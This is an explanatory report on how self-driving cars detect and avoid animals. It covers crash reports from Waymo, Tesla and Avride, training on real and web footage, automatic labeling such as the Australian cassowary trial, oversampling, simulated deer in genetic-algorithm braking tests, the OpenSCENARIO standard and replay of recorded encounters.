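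Musk has little reason to exaggerate this problem, so his remark is fairly good evidence that Tesla's cameras have trouble detecting small, dark animals. He gave no figures for how often the cars miss one. Linternaute reports that Musk is considering using AI to improve the cameras' night images, which could help if the images contain faint traces of an animal that the current software doesn't pick up.

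Dagens PS suggests that lidar would probably help, and notes that Tesla's robotaxis stop at 11 p.m. while Waymo's run all night. Lidar works in the dark, but Waymo's cars have it and still hit cats and dogs at night. The reports don't allow a fair comparison between the two companies, because Tesla's robotaxi fleet is much smaller and runs for fewer hours.

### Whether automated cars hit fewer animals than people do

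An automated car should hit fewer animals than a human driver because it doesn't get tired or look at a phone, and it can brake sooner. Waymo told KTVU that its rate of injury-causing crashes is 11 times lower than that of human drivers.

Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers provides almost no information about animal strikes. It counts only crashes that cause injuries or open airbags, and it uses human crash rates for surface streets. None of Waymo's four reported animal strikes in 2026 injured a person or opened an airbag. A fleet could therefore hit many more cats than human drivers do without affecting the result.

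The available estimates of how often human drivers hit animals are poor, so any comparison with automated vehicles is rough. The Independent cites an estimate that cars hit 5.4 million cats a year in the US, or about one per 610,000 miles driven. At most ten of the animals in Waymo's 18 reports could have been cats, and human drivers would hit that many in about 6 million miles. Waymo has several thousand cars, according to Dagens PS, and even 2,000 cars at average US mileage would cover 22 million miles a year. On these figures, Waymo's cars hit far fewer cats per mile than human drivers do.

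The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak and the comparison heavily favours Waymo. The human figure is an estimate of all collisions, including unreported ones, while Waymo's includes only reported ones. The human estimate also covers the whole country, not just the city streets where Waymo mostly drives, and the article that The Independent cites for it took it from another source.

Using police reports for human drivers would bias the comparison the other way, since few people call the police after hitting a cat. A reliable comparison would also require a lot of driving. Human drivers in urban areas have one police-reported animal crash per 17 million miles, or about six per 100 million miles. A robotaxi fleet with the same crash rate would have a 15% chance of recording three or fewer over that distance. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that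 companies don't have to report their mileage or whether a person was driving, although Waymo publishes its driverless miles.

For deer, the claim is essentially untested. Robotaxis drive mostly in cities, and one reported strike is too few to calculate a useful rate. Silva and Calabrese, in *Emerging opportunities for wildlife with sustainable autonomous transportation*, argue that researchers have uncritically assumed that automated cars will benefit wildlife. Most of the research they reviewed concerns cities and pedestrians, and they doubt that its results apply to wild animals. They still think automated cars could reduce collisions if developers program them to.

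Faster reactions should help with deer too, but mainly when the deer is visible for long enough. A robotaxi's record with dogs on city streets at 40 km/h is a poor guide to how it would handle a deer on an unlit road at 90 km/h, where it has to detect the animal from much farther away.

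## Training on real footage of animals

Some of the crashes in these reports may have happened because a network had trained on too few animals. To address this, developers can gather more real examples by recording animals on purpose, taking photographs from the web or searching the footage their cars have already collected. They also have to label what they find, and they can make the network train on the rare images more often than on the rest.

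### Driving where the animals are

On a collection drive, a team takes a car with the right sensors to a place with many animals. The footage shows the animals from a car's viewpoint and records their movement along with the car's. Ford's deer dataset came from drives like this.

Drives to collect footage can be fairly efficient. In Pakula's South Carolina experiment, a truck covered a 75 km route on 95 nights and met 258 groups of deer. If it drove the route once a night, it met a group about every 28 km. At that rate, ten cars each driving 75 km a night could record 1,000 encounters in 37 nights, and a deer would enter the road in about 110 of those encounters.

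The usual problem in splitting footage into training and test sets is that images from one encounter are nearly identical. If a camera takes 30 images a second and the developers put a random tenth of them in the test set, 99% of the test images will have a neighbor in the training set, taken a thirtieth of a second earlier or later. The network can then score well by memorizing the deer. To avoid this, developers should keep all the images from one encounter, and preferably from one road, in the same set.

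### Photographs from the web

Web photographs cost almost nothing and can show animals that a test fleet may never encounter. For *Spot-the-Camel*, AlNujaidi, AlHabib and AlOdhieb (2023) gathered 250 photographs of camels in deserts, in captivity and on highways. They drew a box around each camel and trained five detectors that could already find everyday objects. They chose camels because collisions with them, in which the animal tends to fall through the windscreen, are often deadly in Saudi Arabia.

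YOLOv8 performed best, followed by CenterNet. CenterNet's average precision (AP) was 83.4 when a predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least half, and 58.0 when averaged over stricter overlap requirements as well. Its average recall was only 33.1, which looks wrong, because AP can't be higher than the share of camels found. The recall figure may count only one detection per image, in which case many photographs must show several camels.

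These scores show that a detector can learn to find camels in web photographs from a very small training set, but not that it would find one from a car. A camel 3 m long, standing side-on 100 m away, covers about 110 of the 3,840 pixels across the camera image in the earlier example. If the detector first shrinks the image to 640 pixels across, the camel covers only 18. A camel that fills half the width of a web photograph covers 320 at that size.

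Web photographs also include few animals in headlights or half hidden by bushes, and they come without lidar or radar readings. If every training image contains a camel, the network gets few examples of things that only look like one, so it may produce many false positives on an ordinary road.

A large enough set of photographs can make up for some of this. *Computer Vision based Animal Collision Avoidance Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* took a detector trained on COCO, which has thousands of labeled examples for most of its classes, and tested it on dashcam clips from YouTube. The detector's AP was 79.5 for cows and 81.1 for dogs, and it missed about 17% of the cows and 14% of the dogs. That is good for a network not trained specifically on road footage. However, the clips showed animals crossing in front of the car, and people probably upload clips in which the animal is easy to see.

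### Searching recordings for rare animals

A company with a large fleet probably has plenty of animals in its recordings and needs a way to find them. One method converts every image into a list of numbers, does the same for a query such as "deer", and ranks the images by how closely their numbers match the query's. People then label the top results.

*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. The team, from Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen University, had people spend eight months checking 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets and marking 90 rare classes, so the team knows which animals a search misses. They also scored searches for each kind of real animal separately. The table gives these scores for NARADIO, the best search method overall, and for GroundingDINO, the open-vocabulary detector. The scores are average precision (AP), which here measures how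 near the top of the ranking the right images come.

| Animal | NARADIO | GroundingDINO |
|---|---|---|
| Deer | 40.9 | 48.0 |
| Sheep | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| Cow | 28.3 | 16.9 |
| Dog | 28.2 | 29.7 |
| Horse | 4.8 | 14.9 |
| Wildlife | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| Cat | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Donkey | 0.1 | 0.0 |

GroundingDINO finds deer fairly well, but its search for cats is close to useless. It is also slow, taking more than 20 hours to search the test images, while a method that prepares its lists of numbers in advance took under six seconds.

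Small objects are much harder to find. BLIP2, one of the other methods, had an average score over all classes of 13.5 for the largest third of objects and 1.5 for the smallest third. The searches also confuse animals with pictures of them. A query for cows returned animal warning signs more often than a query for the signs did.

Search results are therefore biased towards large, clear animals, which a car's detector can probably find already. A developer who trains on them adds many easy examples and few of the distant deer that the detector misses.

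Other methods search for unusual footage in general rather than for a particular animal. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) describes a method that picks out objects unlike the rest of the data and uses a vision-language model to describe them, so that developers can choose which scenes to label. *Semantic-Drive* (2025) describes a search system that runs on a company's own computers. Its developers estimate that this costs about 97% less than sending the footage to a cloud service.

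Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed published account of how much footage such a search discards. The search started with 6.39 million miles of driving. Hand-written rules and a large language model cut this to 6,888 miles, and people then rejected about 70% of those, leaving 0.03% of the total. The published dataset has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each. It puts animals in the same category as debris, flooded roads and roadside fires, so even a separate score for that category would not measure how well a system handles animals in particular.

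*nuReasoning* (2026) has a category for animals on the road. Its developers gave a vision-language model 30-second clips at one image per second and kept a clip only if something unusual had clearly changed how the car drove, for example by making it brake. This removes a lot of irrelevant footage, such as cows in a distant field. But it also removes clips where a deer stood on the verge while the car drove past, and clips where the car should have slowed for an animal and didn't, which may be the most useful footage a company has.

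### Letting software write the labels

People can't label millions of images, so companies use software to label them. The labeling program can be much larger and slower than the one in the car, and it can use images from later in the recording. If it recognizes a deer at 40 m, it can trace the animal back through earlier images and label it at 80 m and 100 m too, where it is only a few dozen pixels long and harder to recognize.

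The car's network can learn the labeling program's mistakes. If the program labels a bush as a deer, the network learns to detect bushes as deer, and if the program misses a deer, the network learns to treat that deer as background. When developers use the improved network to label the next batch, these errors can get worse.

Tesla made the best-known claim for automatic labeling in its release notes for version 10.13 of Full Self-Driving Beta, which an owner leaked in July 2022, according to Nelson Law's *It's a Zoo Out There*. In the notes, which Electrek reprinted, Tesla said that doubling the automatically labeled training set raised animal recall by 34% and cut false positives by 8%.

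Nobody outside Tesla has verified these figures, and the notes don't give the starting values, the animals or the distances. Still, recall can't exceed 100%, so a relative increase of 34% means that it started at 75% or lower. If Tesla meant 34 percentage points, it started at 66% or lower. On either reading, the older software missed at least a quarter of the animals in Tesla's test. (If Tesla meant that the number of misses fell by 34%, there is no such limit.)

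Tesla's later release notes are vaguer. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Beta v10.69 Release Notes* (2022) repeats the 34% claim but leaves out the false positives. In the notes for version 14.3, reproduced in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), Tesla attributed better handling of small animals to reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and gets rewards for good results. Tesla trained the network on harder examples and added rewards for "proactive safety". It claimed a 20% faster reaction time but gave no figure for animals, and six months later Musk still described pets at night as the main problem for Tesla's robotaxis.

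### Ten models for one bird

A field trial in Australia shows in much more detail how automatic labeling can work for a rare animal. The southern cassowary is a large flightless bird, and road deaths threaten its survival. *Endangered Alert* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of roadside cameras in Far North Queensland from February to June 2024. When the system detected a cassowary on or near the road, an electronic sign warned drivers. In an average week the cameras recorded more than 60,000 vehicles and 17 cassowaries.

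The team began with 89 colour photographs from the web and seven thermal images. A large vision-language model found the birds in the photographs, a second program cut them out, and the team blended them into pictures of the empty road. They used these composites to train the first version of YOLOv8 for the roadside computer.

That computer then selected images from the road, mostly ones in which it had detected a cassowary, correctly or not. It sent about 1.5% of its recordings to a cloud server, where the large model labeled them. The team retrained YOLOv8 on these images and the composites, installed the new version and repeated the process, training ten models in all.

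The table gives each model's detection rate on colour images containing a cassowary, averaged over the sightings. The team set each model's threshold so that fewer than 0.4% of images without a bird produced a false detection.

| Model trained on | Detected within 100 m | Detected at 100–200 m |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 18 March | 19.4% | 10.6% |
| 20 March | 32.3% | 6.9% |
| 26 March | 45.3% | 14.7% |
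| 31 March | 45.8% | 6.4% |
| 8 April | 54.5% | 17.1% |
| 10 April | 53.6% | 11.8% |
| 17 April | 71.3% | 25.7% |
| 26 April | 73.7% | 29.9% |
| 18 June | 78.5% | 30.0% |

The first model was very poor, but even a weak model can collect enough images to train a better one. If a bird is in view for 100 images and the model has a 4.2% chance of detecting it in each, the chance of at least one detection is about 99%. The real figure must be lower, because a bird that is hard to detect in one image is usually hard to detect in the next.

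### How the trial kept label errors down

The roadside models trained on labels from the large model in the cloud rather than on their own labels. The large model could reject a shadow that the roadside model had mistaken for a bird. This check is probably the main reason errors didn't build up, although the researchers didn't test the process without it.

They also discarded labels that the large model had assigned with low confidence. This removes some real birds, but a wrong label usually harms training more than a missing image does.

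The large model had trained on few cassowaries, so the team also had it search for related terms such as "flightless bird" and "black ratite" (ratites are the group that includes emus and ostriches). Where several terms produced overlapping boxes, the software kept the best one. This raised the large model's AP on the roadside images from 68.3 to 79.5. On a standard set of photographs, adding related terms improved the scores for 17 of 19 classes but lowered them for sheep and cows, partly because terms such as "llama" and "ibex" matched the wrong animals.

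The team kept the composites in the training set throughout. They knew each bird's position because they had pasted it in, so every new model was trained on some examples with reliable positions.

### What drivers got from it

From 30 April to 30 June, the team ran the warning sign with the 26 April model. The system correctly reported 194 cassowary events, missed six and raised 59 false alarms, giving a recall of 97% and a precision of 77%.

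The 97% is probably too high. The detection models produced the list of sightings, which people then checked against the recordings, so the list may omit birds that no model detected. But a system can do much better on whole events than on single images, because it needs to detect each bird only a few times. It can also reject most errors by combining results over time and between cameras. The cameras took 1.4 million colour images a day, so this model's false-detection rate of 0.35% would mean about 4,900 false detections a day, but the system kept false alarms to about one a day.

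The task would be harder for a car. The roadside cameras were fixed, so the training and test images had the same backgrounds, and some of the improvement must come from learning what that stretch of road looks like. False alarms increased when the weather changed in June. A car's background changes constantly, and at 90 km/h it has only a few seconds to detect a bird. Robotaxis that drive the same streets every night operate in conditions closer to the trial's than a car on a long country journey does.

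### Making rare images count for more

Developers can also give the animal images they already have more influence on training. They can oversample, which means showing the network rare images more often, or reweight, which means increasing the penalty for mistakes on rare classes. On average, showing an image 20 times has much the same effect as multiplying its weight by 20.

Neither method adds new information. If a dataset contains 40 dogs, the network trains on the same 40 dogs over and over and may memorize them. These methods can still help. Tesla's notes for a 2021 version, published by Tesla Oracle, report that changes to oversampling and other tuning raised recall for static obstacles by 7% and precision by 1.5%. The notes don't give a figure for animals.

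Giving animals more weight in training makes the network more likely to misclassify objects from common classes. For example, if a dark upright shape has a 5% chance of being a deer seen from the front and a 95% chance of being a pedestrian, a weight of 20 on animals produces scores of 20 × 5 = 100 for animal and 95 for pedestrian, so the network classifies the shape as an animal. Misclassifying a pedestrian this way is dangerous if the planner gives animals less protection than people. The weighting also distorts the braking decision, because an object with a 1% chance of being an animal gets a score of about 17%.

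Developers can correct the scores after training by dividing the odds of "animal" by 20. The network keeps what it learned about the shape of a deer, and its scores are again close to real probabilities. Developers should then check pedestrians and vehicles separately, since average performance over all classes can improve while performance on pedestrians gets worse.

Training an existing network further on rare examples can also make it worse at what it learned earlier, a problem engineers call forgetting. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) examines this problem in driving models. The researchers merged 14 driving datasets that have text descriptions and found that geese were among the rarest terms. The merged data still had too few rare scenes, so they added more. To limit forgetting, developers can mix ordinary driving into the new training data or keep some of the network's layers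 fixed, as the cassowary team did with half of them.

### Why forecasting gains less

Most of these methods produce single images, which are enough to teach a detector what a deer looks like. A forecaster needs sequences of images to learn what the deer does next.

A forecaster also needs longer recordings than a detector. Ford's uses two seconds of a deer's movement to predict up to four seconds ahead, so a full training example takes six seconds of footage. At 30 images a second, a deer that is in view for only four seconds could provide 120 images for training a detector, but no complete example for the forecaster. Recordings at one image per second, like those in the *nuReasoning* search, are too coarse, since a deer 3 m from the lane can reach it in 1.1 seconds.

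Selecting dramatic footage also biases forecasts of whether deer will cross. Suppose deer cross in 100 of 1,000 encounters, and a search keeps those 100 plus another 100 in which the car slowed but the deer stayed put. Half the deer in the training set cross the road, so the forecaster will overestimate the risk fivefold. This affects detectors much less, because a deer looks similar whether or not it is about to run. To train a forecaster, developers need to keep a random sample of the uneventful encounters too, or correct for the ones they removed.

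Roadside cameras could supply some of the missing sequences. The cassowary system saved 10 to 15 seconds of images before and after each detection, which is long enough to show the animal before a vehicle arrives and after the vehicle passes. If the cameras also measured positions in metres, developers could train a forecaster on those movements. The same equipment beside a road with many deer could record hundreds of encounters with ordinary traffic, including the many in which the deer stays on the grass.

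## Training and testing with simulated animals

Developers who can't record enough animals can simulate them, either to make images and sensor readings for training a detector or to test forecasting and braking software on moving animals. A simulated deer used to train a detector has to look right in each image, but it doesn't have to move. In a braking test, the deer can be a grey box as long as it runs at a realistic moment and in a realistic direction.

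### Rendering, pasting and generating images

A developer can render a deer from a 3D model, as game makers do. The program places the deer in a virtual road scene and calculates what the camera would record. It can also label the image exactly, including the deer's distance, even when a bush hides half the animal. Combining 20 distances, 12 directions, 10 poses and 8 kinds of lighting gives 19,200 images from a single 3D model. But they all show the same animal, so the network may learn that animal's fur and proportions instead of what deer have in common.

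Developers can also paste a photographed animal into a picture of a road, as the Australian team did with cassowaries. The animal's size, position and lighting have to match the scene. With the 3,840-pixel camera from the earlier example, a deer standing side-on should be about 55 pixels long at 100 m and 110 at 50 m, and its feet should meet the road at the right height in the image. A deer photographed at noon will look wrong in a night scene. The network may also learn to rely on the cut edges to detect animals, because in training those edges appear only around animals. Developers can remove that clue by pasting in mailboxes and bushes too.

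A generative video model produces the whole scene from a text description or a starting image. This takes the least work per scene. The labels are less reliable, however, because unless developers can fix the layout in advance, a person or another program has to find the deer in the finished video and estimate how far away it is.

According to *Animal Detection in Man-Made Environments*, detectors trained on pictures of animals in their natural habitats did not work well on animals in man-made surroundings. A network trained only on deer among trees may come to rely on the trees in the background to recognize deer. To address this, the researchers used a partly automated process to generate synthetic images that suit the place where the detector will work.

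### Kangaroos in depth images

Kangaroos are one of the few animals that researchers have simulated with cars in mind. Saleh, Hossny and Nahavandi (2016), in *Kangaroo vehicle collision detection using deep semantic segmentation convolutional neural network*, used a network that assigns each pixel of an image to a class. They cited an insurer's estimate of about 20,000 kangaroo collisions in Australia in 2015, with more than A$75 million in claims.

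Labeled images of kangaroos in traffic were scarce, so for a 2018 study, *Effective Vehicle-Based Kangaroo Detection for Collision Warning Systems Using Region-Based Convolutional Networks*, Saleh and colleagues generated 17,000 synthetic depth images. Each pixel in a depth image records a distance instead of a colour. Depth images are easier to simulate because they require an accurate shape and position for the animal, but not realistic fur, shadows or headlights.

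Their detector picks out regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. They trained it on some of the synthetic images, and it scored an AP of 92 on the synthetic test sets. They report that this was more than 37% better than the other detectors they tried.

However, the same software generated the training and test images, so the score measures only how well the network found simulated kangaroos. Saleh and colleagues also tested it on real depth images without further training, which is the test that matters for a car. In their abstract, they describe its accuracy on these images as "resilient" but give no figure.

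Real depth images have flaws that simulated ones may lack. The lidar in the earlier example gets about 12 points from a deer 100 m away, so a real depth image of a distant kangaroo would be mostly gaps. A network trained on complete outlines might miss the animal.

### Measuring the gap between simulated and real images

Engineers call this problem the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between how well a network performs on simulated data and on real data. Developers can measure it by training the same network on different sets of images and testing each version on the same real images. The scores below are invented.

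| Training images | AP on simulated deer | AP on real deer |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 50 | 60 |
| Simulated only | 92 | 45 |
| Real and simulated | 90 | 68 |

The network trained only on simulated images scores 47 points lower on real deer than on simulated ones. But adding simulated images to the real training images raises the score on real deer from 60 to 68. A developer who tested only on simulated deer would choose the network that scores lowest on real deer.

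*Enhancing Object Detection Accuracy in Autonomous Vehicles Using Synthetic Data* (2024) reports that adding synthetic data improved detection in driving scenes on every measure. The study covered driving scenes in general, so it is only indirect evidence for deer. Rare objects might gain more than common ones such as cars, which already have plenty of real examples. But a deer's fur and changing shape are harder to simulate than a car's body.

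Developers can also rebuild a recorded scene in the simulator and run the detector on both versions. Suppose it first detects the real deer at 60 m and the simulated one at 85 m. At 90 km/h, every braking test in that simulator would give the car one more second to react than it would have on the road. An average over all images could hide the problem, because the gap is probably widest for distant deer at night.

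### Searching for the hardest deer

To test braking, Font and Brown (2021), in *Investigating the effects of roadside cover on safe speeds for autonomous driving*, simulated deer running out in front of an automated car. They used a search program that could change five settings to find the deer that was hardest to avoid.

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Starting distance from the centre of the lane | 4–30 m |
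| Starting direction | From directly away from the car, through straight across the road, to directly towards the car |
| Top speed | 5–18 m/s |
| Time to reach 63% of top speed | 0.75–5 s |
| Distance from the car at which the deer turns | 20–120 m |

Every deer starts 60 m farther along the road than the car and speeds up. When the car comes within the turning distance, the deer chooses a new direction at random, slows down if the turn is sharp, and then speeds up again. The new direction is on average 136° away from the direction of the car, so the deer usually runs away at an angle. Font and Brown based these directions on a study of black-tailed deer that people had approached on foot, since there was little data on how deer move in front of cars.

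The search program is a genetic algorithm, a method modeled on evolution. It starts with a group of deer with different settings, runs each one against the car several times, and scores it by how close it comes to the car. It then mixes and randomly alters the settings of the highest-scoring deer to make the next generation. Each setting has 32 possible values, which allows about 34 million different deer, too many to try one by one.

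Font and Brown tested two simulated cars. One only brakes, at 0.6 g (5.9 m/s²), as soon as it detects the deer. The other can also steer. Its software plans the next second of driving ten times a second. It assumes the deer will keep its current velocity and looks for a path that stays on the road and misses the deer by 2 m. Steering uses some of the tyres' grip, so a car cornering at 0.4 g has only about 0.45 g left for braking. Both cars detect any deer within 60 m unless trees hide it, and both react instantly.

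The steering car avoided a collision in 98% of the tested combinations of speed and direction when the deer ran in a straight line at a constant speed. It failed mainly when the deer ran directly toward it at close to top speed.

### Safe speeds beside trees

In the first experiment, there were either no trees or trees starting 4, 7 or 10 m from the centre of the lane. At each speed, Font and Brown ran the search for 100 generations and then tested the hardest deer 100 times against each car.

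The researchers concluded that where deer collisions are likely and there are no trees, both the steering car and the braking car should probably stay below about 19 m/s (68 km/h). With trees 4 m from the centre of the lane (about 2 m from its edge), even 13 m/s (47 km/h) could be too fast. The 13 m/s figure is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 15 m/s as the lowest speed tested. The steering car generally did better than the braking car when trees hid the deer, but about the same in the open.

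The limit for open roads depends on a deer that behaves unusually, running a long way towards the car. If the deer instead ran straight across the road 60 m ahead, a car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 0.6 g would not hit it, because the car would stop in 34 m.

Some of the deer the simulation allows may also accelerate faster than real deer can. The quickest averages 15 m/s² over its first 0.75 seconds, three times the acceleration assumed in the earlier examples. Font and Brown don't report which settings the search chose, so it isn't clear how much the results depend on such deer.

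The second experiment looked for a safe speed at each point along a road with a patch of trees 80 m long. The steering car began at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and the program lowered its speed until 20 generations of deer failed to cause a collision. The safe speed fell as the car approached the trees, and it fell further when the trees were closer to the road. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite about distance, but the rest of the paper supports this reading.)

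The safe speed rose again near the end of the trees, but only because every simulated deer started 60 m ahead of the car, which put it past the trees. Font and Brown warn against speeding up there, because a real deer could step out much closer to the car. The safe speeds also varied when they repeated the search, partly because 20 generations weren't always enough to find the hardest deer. A speed can therefore seem safe only because the search failed to find a deer that would cause a collision.

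Font and Brown present the experiments as a demonstration of a method, not as advice on speed limits. A carmaker could put its own software and sensor range into the simulation, work out speeds for real roads in advance and store them in the car's map.

### A simulator with a human driver

The work grew out of an earlier driving simulator at Lafayette College in Pennsylvania, where Brown taught engineering. According to the college's *Project Catches Deer in the Headlights of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), his students built it from scratch. The driver wears a headset and sits in a chair that tilts and moves sideways as they react to a deer. In the first version, the road was a repeating 400 m stretch with a deer placed at random on either side.

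The simulated deer's path depended on settings such as how fast it accelerated, which way it turned, how far it strayed from that direction and how long it ran before turning again. Because the deer turned after a set time, a deer with the same settings would presumably turn at the same moment whether or not the driver braked. In Font and Brown's later simulation, the deer turns when the car comes within a certain distance, so braking can delay the turn.

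The students simulated ten deer in each generation and used a genetic algorithm to make them harder to avoid. Brown reasoned that if people almost always hit a particular deer, engineers have a clear goal of designing a car that avoids it. The college's article gives no results, such as how many deer people hit or whether any automated car did better.

The search can also find cases that teach engineers nothing because no driver or software could avoid the deer. If a deer jumps out 10 m in front of a car travelling at 90 km/h, the car reaches it in 0.4 seconds. The search would be more useful if it kept only cases where the car could have avoided the deer by acting differently, for example by slowing down when the deer first came into view.

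### Hard deer and ordinary deer

Testing against the most dangerous simulated deer is a good way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often a car will hit deer on the road. Font and Brown note that such deer may never appear on a real road.

Suppose that one deer in 1,000 is hard to avoid and the other 999 are ordinary. Car A hits 90% of the hard deer and 1% of the ordinary ones, and Car B hits 50% of the hard deer and 2% of the ordinary ones. Over 1,000 encounters, Car A would hit about 11 deer and Car B would hit about 20, but Car B would look much better in a test with only hard deer.

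Toyota and Virginia Tech based their tests on what deer and drivers usually do. They set the test conditions using crash data, recordings of ordinary driving and radar scans of deer, as described in Toyota's *Animal Pre-Collision System (PCS) Test Scenarios*. Tests like these are better for estimating a crash rate, as long as the recordings include enough deer, but they are more likely to miss a rare combination, such as a deer that turns back when it is almost across. A developer needs both kinds of test and should report their results separately.

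Newer tools search for hard test cases in any kind of traffic. *CORTEX-AVD* (2025) describes one that turns a text description into scenes for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and uses a genetic algorithm to make them more likely to be hard. A developer could presumably use it to test encounters with deer, but the quality of the tests would be limited by the rules that control how the deer move.

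### Matching a simulated deer to real ones

Unlike real deer, Font and Brown's simulated deer always starts running as soon as the simulation begins and always turns before the car gets closer than 20 m. Some of the Ohio deer that Blackwell and colleagues tested didn't react before the truck reached them, so a realistic simulated deer would sometimes stay where it is. It would also be more likely to cross if another deer had just crossed.

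Developers could check a simulated deer by repeating the Ohio team's 63 approaches in simulation, with the same speeds and starting distances. They could then compare how often the simulated and real deer fled, how far away the truck was when they fled, and how often they crossed. The real deer crossed in 23 of the 63 approaches. With so few approaches, the true crossing rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 48%, so a simulated deer with any rate in that range would fit the data.

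The test is stricter if a simulated deer must also match the South Carolina deer, which crossed much less often. The simulated deer would then have to respond to its surroundings, such as its distance from the road and which side the nearest cover is on.

A simulated deer that matched the results from both sites could still run unrealistically. The published results give the distance at which deer fled and whether they crossed, but a simulator requires the deer's position and speed at every moment of the run. Font and Brown call for better data on how deer move, which roadside cameras could provide.

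Until someone tests how real deer respond to early braking, developers could run each test with several versions of the simulated deer, including one that ignores the braking, one that freezes and one that bolts. If the car avoids all of them, the result doesn't depend on which version is right. If early braking helps with only one version, developers can't yet tell whether it would help on the road.

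### Animals in the OpenSCENARIO standard

Companies often exchange simulated tests in OpenSCENARIO, a standard format published by the industry body ASAM that describes the road users in a test and what they do. In the XML version of the format, an animal is a type of pedestrian. ASAM's *Enumeration PedestrianCategory* lists three categories of pedestrian in version 1.4: "animal", "pedestrian" and an outdated one for wheelchairs. Version 1.0 already included animals.

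The category doesn't distinguish a moose from a cat or include any animal behaviour, so whoever writes a test has to supply the movement. According to ASAM's *Storyboard and entities*, a test can change an object's position, speed or controller (the program that steers it) when a condition is met. For example, a simple deer could stand still until the car is 69 m away and then run across the road. A more realistic deer would need a controller that chooses between fleeing, freezing and staying put.

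A simulator that labels animals as pedestrians could hide a fault in the software under test. Some simulators bypass the sensors and give the forecaster each object's class directly. Autoware's neural forecaster, for example, publishes forecasts for pedestrians but not for animals, so if the simulator labels a deer as a pedestrian, the car could pass the test and still have no forecast for a real deer.

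ASCS's *Animal* shows that OpenLABEL, ASAM's related standard for labeling recordings, gives animals their own class alongside humans and vehicles. A developer who turns a labeled recording into an OpenSCENARIO test therefore has to move each animal into the pedestrian group, and should check that the software under test still receives it as an animal.

### Generated driving scenes

A driving world model is a neural network that generates what a car's sensors would record as the car moves through an invented scene. It can produce an animal's image and behaviour together. In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, built on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model trained on a very large set of videos. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce lidar readings as well as camera images.

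Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a text instruction. They can also alter the road layout, the behaviour of other road users and the car's route. Waymo claims the model can simulate events that are almost impossible to record in large numbers. The company's examples include encounters with an elephant, a lion and a Texas longhorn (a breed of cattle).

The examples include no deer, dogs or cats, the animals that Waymo's cars are known to have hit. The announcement also reports no measured improvement on real roads, such as a higher share of animals detected or fewer struck. Waymo presents the model as a way to prepare its cars for rare situations and test them more rigorously. It could plausibly do both, but a realistic video of an elephant is not evidence that the cars will handle real deer better.

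The generated lidar readings need checking too. Waymo's cars have scanned few large animals, so the model's lidar returns for an elephant have to be based mostly on video and on data from other objects. Readings for deer would be easier to check, because developers could compare them with measurements that researchers in Michigan have made of how strongly deer coats reflect laser pulses.

An animal's behaviour is harder to check than its appearance. A model trained on videos will learn how animals behave when somebody is filming them, and that behaviour may be calmer or more dramatic than usual. Its deer could look realistic but flee at the wrong distance. If the controls for other road users also work for animals, engineers could use them to set a realistic flight distance.

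For deer, the model's most useful feature may be that it can convert ordinary dashcam footage into camera and lidar data for Waymo's own sensors. Drivers have posted many clips of deer running into the road, which show real movement. Like other dramatic footage, though, these clips are a biased sample.

### Replaying a real encounter

After a crash or near miss with an animal, developers can replay the recorded sensor data through a changed version of the software. If they keep the car on its original path, the recording shows exactly what the sensors would have picked up. They can then check whether the new version detects the animal earlier, classifies it correctly or sends a braking command sooner.

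When the new software version brakes or steers differently, the car is no longer where it was in the recording, so the simulator has to generate sensor readings from the new position. Waymo claims that its world model does this more realistically than methods that only reconstruct the recorded scene, which break down when the new route is too different. But even if the sensor readings are perfect, the recorded animal doesn't react to the car's new movements.

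Suppose a car passed a deer at 90 km/h and the deer stepped into the lane one second later. In the replay, the new software detects the deer from 100 m and brakes gently, at 2 m/s², so the car reaches the deer after five seconds instead of four. The deer steps into the lane at that moment, and the new software appears to have caused a collision. A real deer might have waited for the slower car to pass, run for the trees or crossed much earlier.

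The error can also favour the new software. If a deer in the recording runs straight across the road, a car that brakes early will miss it in every replay. In reality, the braking might have made the deer freeze in the lane. Uber's replay of its 2018 crash had a similar limitation, because the woman in the recording couldn't respond to the car slowing down.

Avride called the duck's death in Austin a "wildlife collision", according to Axios' *Residents say self-driving car killed duck in Mueller* (2026). The company told TechCrunch that it had replayed the scene several times in simulation and was considering improvements to its technology, according to The Machine Record's *Mueller resident says an Avride self-driving car ran over and killed*. Avride doesn't seem to have said what the replays showed.

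Replay suits this crash better than most. According to the copy of Avride's federal report published by Platform Aeronaut, the duck was lying in the road and the car drove straight ahead. If the duck was in view early enough, the main thing to test is whether the changed software detects it and brakes, which can be done with the original recording and without a model of how ducks behave. A model would be needed only if the changed software made the car approach slowly enough for the duck to get up and walk away.
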